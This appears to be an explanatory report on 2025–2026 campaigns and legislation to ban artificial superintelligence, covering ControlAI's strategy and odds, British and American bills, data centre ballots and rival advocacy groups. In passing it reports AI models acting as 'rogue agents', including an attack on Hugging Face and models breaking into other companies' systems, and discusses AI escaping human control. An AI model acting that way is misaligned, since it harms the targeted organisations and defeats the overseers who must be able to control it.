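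Few bills from backbench MPs become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills mainly as a way to raise awareness and pressure ministers, and Sobel's bill has done some of both. In the terms used for earlier campaigns, it has reached the agenda but not become a rule. A British law would also have limited effect by itself, because companies could build superintelligence in other countries.

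### Burnham's call for guardrails

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which Burnham wants to call the Manchester Compact:

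- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of this is a ban. Sobel's bill would prohibit a system capable of overcoming human authorities, even if it has not tried to. Burnham's principle would apparently allow a company to build that system as long as people could keep control of it. A campaigner would reply that nobody knows how to guarantee that control, and Burnham's advisers partly agree. In a letter he cited to the committee, the AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable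 systems.

The British government created a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and budgeted another £500 million for work that includes testing advanced models and defending against cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute will also propose international standards. But the G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and any of them could refuse to sign. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

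### How much of this was ControlAI's doing?

ControlAI and Sobel were asking for new laws before the summer's incidents. An article that appears to be Sobel's, reposted by plawiuk (2025), called in December 2025 for a law against pursuing superintelligence. The kill-switch amendment came four months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents gave Sobel a much better argument for a ban he already wanted. Writing in support of the bill, he called them an early warning shot. Within about six weeks of the first disclosure, ControlAI had a complete bill, an MP to introduce it and dozens of politicians willing to endorse it. Research on policy windows suggests that this kind of preparation matters.

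The incidents explain the growth in attention much better than the campaign does. ControlAI had been briefing politicians for nineteen months before July 2026, but in that time the government neither introduced its promised AI law nor proposed a ban. Burnham, who became prime minister that month, told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before May, while Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, was prime minister.

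Burnham gave other reasons for his warning. He relied on the AI Security Institute's letter, and had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said that the attackers had used AI, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In most of these attacks, people were using AI as a tool, which is a different problem from superintelligence, but the attacks made AI look dangerous to ministers whose own departments could be targeted.

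Burnham cited experts rather than campaigners, as British ministers had done over leaded petrol. But the AI Security Institute, unlike the experts on lead, has not recommended what the campaigners want. The September letter to Burnham might have had some influence on his plans for the G20. Within four weeks of receiving it, he told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. But Britain was going to hold the presidency anyway, and AI was an obvious subject for a prime minister to choose that autumn.

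Burnham would therefore probably have called for guardrails even if ControlAI had never existed. But ControlAI was very likely necessary for that particular bill in September 2026. Without ControlAI, another MP might have proposed a ban after the Hugging Face attack, but probably later, with a rougher text and fewer supporters. The bill is a real achievement for a small staff, though it is still a long way from making anyone safer.

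### The fight over state AI laws

One of the clearest victories for supporters of AI regulation in the United States was the defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators then made this moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal money. TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

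The opponents had one demand, to remove the clause, but formed an unusually varied coalition. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators signed letters against it. The coalition also included trade unions, child safety organisations such as Common Sense Media, social conservatives, and groups concerned with AI safety, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the successful amendment, was especially worried about children online and about musicians in her state, Tennessee, whose voices AI could imitate. Very few of these people were campaigning mainly against superintelligence.

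The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then abandoned it. After that the clause was clearly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The result still fits the research on lobbying, in which varied coalitions did better on issues that attract a lot of attention. Governors could defend state powers and parents could defend chatbot laws without agreeing about the future of AI.

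The vote created no new safety rule, but it left states free to make their own. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This rule is binding, so it got further than the British bill, which Sobel introduced a year later. But it does not forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

The 99 votes of 2025 settled the question for only a few months, and supporters of the states' freedom to regulate AI have had to keep defending it ever since, as tends to happen at the upkeep stage. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden some state rules on AI safety. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's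 national standard was too weak to justify overriding state rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that any override should be narrow and said the company would revise the text to give states a clearer role.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

American lawmakers proposed a ban on superintelligence two weeks after Sobel did. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

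The bill has two main parts. The first would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly the amount experts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Developers also could not modify systems above this threshold during the pause.

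Under the bill, a person who broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office. The bill therefore covers enforcement in more detail than most campaign demands do, at least on paper.

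Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* made the same connection. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. ControlAI had briefed many congressional offices and may have had some influence, but no public evidence shows that it shaped the bill's text. If it did not, two sets of politicians came to support a ban in the same month by different routes, which makes any one campaign look less necessary.

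The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said the bill was unlikely to pass when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. In November 2026 the Democrats won both. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, then called for her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. The current bills will expire when that Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

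Supporters of a ban would still need far more votes than the Democrats have. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, which is unlikely, overriding a veto by Trump would also take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

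Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger AI regulation, thinks smaller measures have a better chance, such as protecting employees who report dangers, requiring incident reports and improving security against the theft of AI models. He believes the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for acting on AI, and he guesses that a bigger policy change would take another event at least as shocking. This is one observer's opinion, but it fits the order of events in Britain.

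### The votes against data centres

American voters dealt the AI industry its most direct defeats on 3 November 2026, in local ballots about data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 measures, including about 33 that passed and restricted data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states, where voters opposed data centres in nearly every case. The counts differ, but both indicate that most of these communities wanted limits.

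The voters were mostly concerned about their own towns. A data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and residents feared higher bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also reports complaints about water use and air pollution. In an AP-NORC poll that year, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A resident could vote for a restriction for any of these reasons even if they used a chatbot every day and had never heard of superintelligence.

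Many of these measures are already binding local rules, unlike either proposed ban on superintelligence. They should also be fairly easy to enforce, because a data centre is too large to hide and usually needs planning permission and a grid connection. A local authority can stop it by refusing either one. Campaigners against the American supersonic airliner had a similar advantage because Congress controlled the project's funding.

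However, a town controls only its own land. A company that loses a vote can look for a site in the next county or another country, and these measures don't limit what it does with the computers it already has. If enough places refuse, new computing capacity will become slower and more expensive to build, which could delay the most powerful models somewhat. A company could also win over many of these voters by paying for its own power supply and using less water. The White House has already obtained voluntary promises from companies on electricity and infrastructure costs.

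## Could one well-funded organisation win a ban on superintelligence?

ControlAI wants a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would apply everywhere, unlike a local vote on data centres. It believes it could win one if donors gave it enough money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and co-authors Amadori and Alfour put the odds in 2026 at roughly 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million.

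The three write that negotiating, implementing and enforcing a ban is "not the work of a single non-profit" and would take a powerful coalition of countries. They claim that ControlAI alone could make enough governments want a ban, and that governments would then do the rest. This would fall short of solving the problem alone, but it would be more than any campaign group described so far has achieved by itself.

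### Is lack of awareness the main obstacle?

Miotti and colleagues argue that the officials who negotiate security agreements rarely take up a bold position on their own. They respond to colleagues, advisers, the news, legislators and voters. A ban on superintelligence could become a priority if warnings reached them from all these directions, but they would ignore warnings that came only from one small faction.

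ControlAI thinks the warnings haven't reached lawmakers because hardly anyone has delivered them. Its staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times when the plan came out, and most of those lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. They also hadn't heard of the 2023 statement in which the heads of leading AI companies joined scientists in calling that risk a global priority. About half of the British politicians ControlAI briefed later signed its own statement, but that statement asked for regulation, not a ban.

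The plan's other main argument is that almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. American campaigns over abortion cost roughly $400 million in 2024 because the two sides had to compete with each other. ControlAI expects much less conflict over extinction, so it thinks it could win with far less money.

But people who want to survive can still oppose a ban. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Yet on 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can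 make it safe. A politician could accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still find one of these reasons convincing.

Awareness has also grown since ControlAI published its plan. British ministers have now heard the case for a ban and declined to support one. Their refusal suggests that ignorance is only one of the obstacles, though it doesn't refute the plan, which calls for much wider awareness.

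### What the money would pay for

With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. About six more would brief state legislators. ControlAI would also run campaigns as large as its current British one in the other G7 countries and at the European Union's institutions. Another $5 million would let it keep at least one person in almost every G20 country.

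ControlAI would also spend about $16 million on advertising. It expects this to show Americans its messages about two billion times, ten times its present reach. On its most cautious estimate, each American adult would see the adverts only about three times, but it assumes people must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. It could instead show the adverts 30 times to a tenth of adults, but most Americans would then miss them, and its plan depends on awareness spreading throughout society. With $500 million or more, it expects to reach everyone at least a dozen times.

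Some people who see the adverts would join ControlAI's mailing list, which it hopes to expand from 180,000 to two million subscribers. About 2% of subscribers currently act on each request to contact a politician. At that rate, one request to two million subscribers would produce 40,000 messages. In Britain, however, such messages added very few signatures.

ControlAI has some evidence that its methods can spread. It sets numerical targets that inexperienced staff can work towards, and its only employee in Canada had never worked in policy before prompting several parliamentary hearings. But other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied many of the witnesses for those hearings.

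Staff at ControlAI expect later employees to do at least as well as the first ones, because the briefings keep improving and each new supporter makes the next politician easier to persuade. But later employees could also do worse, because the most sympathetic politicians probably accept meetings first. Recruitment of supporters in Britain slowed after the first year.

Donors could afford the $50 million a year that ControlAI wants for its long shot. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten foundations will together spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and other subjects. That is $100 million a year, only a fifth of the $500 million a year that ControlAI wants for better odds. With that larger budget, ControlAI would also like to pay for other organisations that take different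 approaches, so its 30% estimate isn't really for one organisation working alone.

### Six barriers to a ban

In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues say they estimated their odds "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six barriers. They don't give separate odds for each barrier. The percentages below are only illustrative, and each one assumes that ControlAI has already passed the barriers above it.

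| Barrier | Who controls it | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast | ControlAI | 80% |
| Its money buys at least as much as its cautious estimates assume, such as advert views per dollar | ControlAI and the sellers of advertising | 80% |
| The approach works at $50 million a year, and the money continues if a ban takes longer than a year | ControlAI and its donors | 80% |
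| The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the US and two or three other major countries | Campaigners, the press, politicians and events | 50% |
| Governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to make the ban effective | Governments and everyone who influences them | 50% |
| Major powers, including the US and China, join and enforce a ban, or its members can deter everyone else | Governments | 10% |

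Multiplying the six chances gives 1.3%. To reach 10%, they would have to average about 68%, and to reach 30%, about 82%. If ControlAI were certain to pass the first three barriers, the total would still be only 2.5%. Raising the last chance from 10% to 50% would instead bring the total to 6.4%. Even an excellent organisation could therefore have poor odds, because the odds depend so much on what governments do.

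The plan's original title promised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. Readers objected because the number was based only on a gut feeling. One asked why the chance with $500 million was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and another wanted to see a record of successful forecasts. The authors changed the title and replied that two of them had separately guessed similar figures. One of the two had started by estimating a chance for each barrier, but stopped because listing more barriers tends to lower the result even when the goal is no harder.

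This worry is reasonable. If several major countries came to see extinction from AI as urgent, their governments might be far more willing to negotiate than they are today, and 10% could be much too low for the last barrier. But the agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence, since colleagues who designed a strategy together are likely to have missed the same problems with it.

ControlAI also doesn't estimate how likely a ban would be without the $50 million. A donor needs to know how much the money would change the chance of a ban, and events can change that chance with or without the money. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans in November 2026. If so, AI became a leading issue in the United States before anyone had given ControlAI $50 million.

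AI's growing importance to voters could make the fourth barrier easier to overcome but the fifth harder, because a government could respond to their complaints about data centres without doing anything about superintelligence.

### Could the warnings backfire?

Some critics fear that ControlAI could make superintelligence more likely. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he was worried about AI, and former OpenAI employees with similar worries founded Anthropic. Both companies sped up the AI race. Politicians who learn that AI could overpower a government may decide that their own country needs it first.

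An older precedent is the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme. But Einstein and Szilard were asking the government to speed up research, while ControlAI wants governments to prevent it.

ControlAI replies that the founders of AI companies did what people in their jobs usually do, with entrepreneurs starting businesses and researchers doing research. It argues that in a democracy many people share such a decision, which should favour caution. It adds that a leader who really understood the danger would see that nobody could control superintelligence, so it would be useless as a weapon. The critics answer that politicians' job is to gain power, and that they will want AI for armies and for controlling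 their own people whatever the risk. On this view, only a mass movement prepared to overrule those at the top could stop superintelligence.

American leaders drew different conclusions from the same warnings in 2026, which gives both sides some support. President Donald Trump met the heads of the AI companies after the summer's incidents, accepted their promise to police themselves, and then renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. His vice president, JD Vance, told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

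Advocacy was probably more likely to backfire in 2015 than it is now. Companies and governments already know that AI is powerful and are spending enormous sums on it, so another briefing is unlikely to start a race. It could still draw in a country that has so far stayed out, or encourage an army to ask for more money.

### Opposition from the industry

ControlAI expects AI companies to lobby harder as they get closer to superintelligence, whether or not ControlAI's own budget grows. Its staff estimate that the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on influence. They argue that ControlAI could grow a hundredfold but the industry could hardly do the same, because it would have to spend tens of billions.

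The industry's response may depend more on the threat it faces than this suggests. The makers of leaded petrol fought hardest when regulators came close to banning their main product. A ban on superintelligence would threaten AI companies less directly, since they could keep selling current systems and build specialised ones. But several have made superintelligence their goal, and investors have valued them on that basis.

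Companies can also support a weaker rule, which is a better option for them than denying the danger. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP. Amodei's proposal of 30 November goes much further. Common Dreams reports that it includes safety tests with government power to block a model, independent evaluators inside companies, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor.

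A legislator who wants to act but fears the consequences of a ban may find a proposal like this attractive. ControlAI has anticipated this problem, and wants people to worry specifically about extinction because it thinks a vague dislike of AI will lead to half-measures. In September, Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the threat.

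That claim is too strong. A delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, or governments time to negotiate a ban. But it could also remove the sense of urgency, as the 1963 partial nuclear test ban did.

### Winning over the United States and China

The final barrier would remain even if ControlAI persuaded most of the world. ControlAI focuses on the G7, which excludes China, because these are the most powerful countries it is confident campaigners can influence democratically.

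Miotti proposes that countries ban superintelligence at home and make agreements with one another, without creating a global regulator. They would deter other countries from building it, partly through their control over the advanced chips that developers need. This is more realistic than waiting for every government to sign, but it depends heavily on the United States, whose companies and export rules provide much of that control. If the United States did not join, the other countries would have to deter it as well.

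Trump's administration is far from supporting a ban. One of his executive orders rules out even mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard. A supporter of ControlAI therefore argued that at least 90% of the organisation's growth should be in the United States. ControlAI plans to spend about 60% of its advertising budget there. It thinks two or three determined middle-sized countries could still begin negotiations, as Canada did for landmines. But a superintelligence ban without the leading developers would be more like the nuclear weapons ban, and would leave every country exposed to the threat of a single uncontrolled system.

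China has given mixed signals. Leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risks, and in 2024 the Communist Party called for systems to oversee AI safety. But in 2026 the government was reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres.

Controls on chips may not be enough, because a country that steals a trained model can skip much of the expensive work. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing trained models from American companies. He wants Congress to require better security and tighten export controls, which he believes would also strengthen the American position in any future treaty talks.

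In September 2026, Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* found little sign that governments were preparing to act together. Burnham has since proposed an international agreement, but on human control of AI rather than a ban. The last barrier is still the hardest, and advertising in democracies can affect only part of it.

### Should a campaign mention other harms from AI?

ControlAI ran three campaigns in its first year, including one against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). Since late 2024 it has campaigned only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. It counts a politician's public statement as a success only if the statement mentions that risk or preventing superintelligence, and it considers it a failure when staff spend time promoting concerns about jobs, AI ethics or autonomous weapons.

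Miotti and colleagues use environmentalism as a warning. They say it has become very prominent but has generally failed to achieve its goals, partly because it includes anyone who likes the idea of the environment. They argue that its links with anti-capitalist groups led it to oppose useful responses to climate change, such as nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies.

The history in earlier sections supports part of ControlAI's argument. Germany closed reactors while it was still burning coal, largely because the antinuclear and environmental movements had developed together. But environmentalists also helped to get rid of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals, so calling environmentalism a general failure is much too harsh. Both campaigns had precise demands, so they support ControlAI's case for focus better than its verdict on environmentalism does.

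Environmentalism also shows that a cause can lose bipartisan support. The US Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and a Republican president signed the law. In 2022 Congress passed the country's largest climate law with no Republican votes. If voters associate a cause with one party, the other party has a reason to oppose it, and any resulting law may not survive the next election.

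A narrow demand does not prevent partisan opposition. The failed cap-and-trade campaign had a narrow demand, yet most Republicans opposed it. Fossil fuel companies had good reasons to fund opposition, and the two parties increasingly disagreed on many other subjects.

Opinion on AI safety hasn't yet divided in this way. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. Several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI. But the American bills to ban superintelligence come from the left, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described them as a proposal by leading progressives. ControlAI has offered its own draft to offices in both parties, which is a sensible precaution.

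### PauseAI's case for a movement

PauseAI thinks briefings fail for a different reason. A politician may believe the briefing and still do nothing, because no voter has asked for action and powerful companies are asking for the opposite. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but said she needed more public support.

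ControlAI and PauseAI both want public pressure and differ mainly in how they would create it. PauseAI believes signatures and newsletters need local groups to support them. Its volunteers train other volunteers, who then recruit people they know.

PauseAI cites research by the sociologist Doug McAdam on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who didn't to have friends taking part and previous experience of organising. If this applies to AI, advertising could persuade many people to send an email but far fewer to give up their weekends.

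PauseAI has built groups in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, but it is still very small. About 300 people attended its London march in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest until then. A founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints they have about AI. The branch tries to bring every conversation back to extinction, but a movement ten times as large would find that harder.

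Critics also fear that more skilled political operators could take over the public support PauseAI creates. AI companies might, for example, set up an approved safety body that restricts everyone else's research and exempts their own. PauseAI answers that a clear demand and a code of conduct will help it resist, and that its central office can withdraw a local group's right to use its name. These rules could stop a group from misrepresenting the campaign, but they couldn't stop a legislature from adding an exemption to a law.

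### Leicht's case against one

Shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular campaigning would probably do more harm than good. Leicht says movements need a fixed demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If a movement had organised around a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations, its demand would already have been unworkable by 2025.

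American lawmakers chose the same number for their pause a year later. The Standard notes that their bill would let a new AI secretary adjust the limit every year. This partly answers the objection. A ban on superintelligence is also less likely to go out of date because it describes what a system could do, but enforcing it would still require technical limits that somebody has to revise.

Leicht adds that supporters can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the numbers stop falling, and the campaigns against lead and CFCs had blood tests and air samples to guide them. ControlAI shares this disadvantage, since its targets are numbers of politicians and statements, which don't measure the danger.

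Leicht's third concern is credibility. When the Senate protected state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the public opposition was genuine. Leicht thinks the other side could have dismissed it as fake if wealthy donors had paid to organise it. A clumsy protest could also embarrass experts who work quietly with governments. Moderates can benefit from a radical flank, but Leicht argues that this requires a clear distinction between the two, which would be hard to maintain if they shared donors.

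Events in 2026 have weakened part of this case. Leicht thought the argument about losing control of AI was too complicated to attract a mass following, but models have since broken into other companies' systems, in incidents that no campaign group made up. The worry about paid support has become more important for ControlAI, which wants to spend millions on advertising and then present the resulting emails as the views of voters.

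Leicht would prefer a variety of organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as artists, workers or young people. One example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. These organisations are narrow in a different way from ControlAI, because they start from harms their members already care about. They could help pass many useful AI laws without asking for a ban on superintelligence.

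### The Pro-Human alliances

The Future of Life Institute has tried to win much wider support for a ban. In October 2025 it published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. The statement combined a single demand with very different supporters, as the most successful campaigns in earlier research did, but signatories did not have to do anything beyond signing.

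*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. It repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but as one of 33 principles. Others concern monopolies, privacy, labels for AI-generated content, chatbots that harm children, and legal responsibility for companies. The wider range of issues gives churches, parents and trade unions a reason to join, and some of them may come to support a ban they would not otherwise have considered.

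The public seems to like most of these ideas. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Of these voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. The institute paid for the poll in support of its own declaration, and a choice between two short statements doesn't show what people would give up for a ban. Still, the small gap suggests that a campaign can talk openly about superintelligence instead of presenting itself as being about more familiar problems.

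The declaration also shows how a long list can grow longer. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, supported its "spirit" in a separate statement and added eight policies of its own. These cover subjects such as collective bargaining, copyright and retraining, but none mentions superintelligence. Unions have good reasons to care about these subjects, but a government could adopt all eight policies without addressing the danger that concerns ControlAI.

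The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and one of its founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It states that "no single organization can redirect the course of AI development alone" and that it has built a coalition that can. Most of the history of earlier campaigns supports the claim about single organisations, but the claim that this coalition can succeed is as untested as ControlAI's odds.

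The coalition plans to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, develop persuasive messages, design safer AI systems and create a market for them. A ban on superintelligence is not among its five programmes. Its members could give a ban political support that ControlAI would struggle to win alone, but someone would still have to draft the law, find a legislator to introduce it and keep the other members from giving it up for a policy that is easier to pass.
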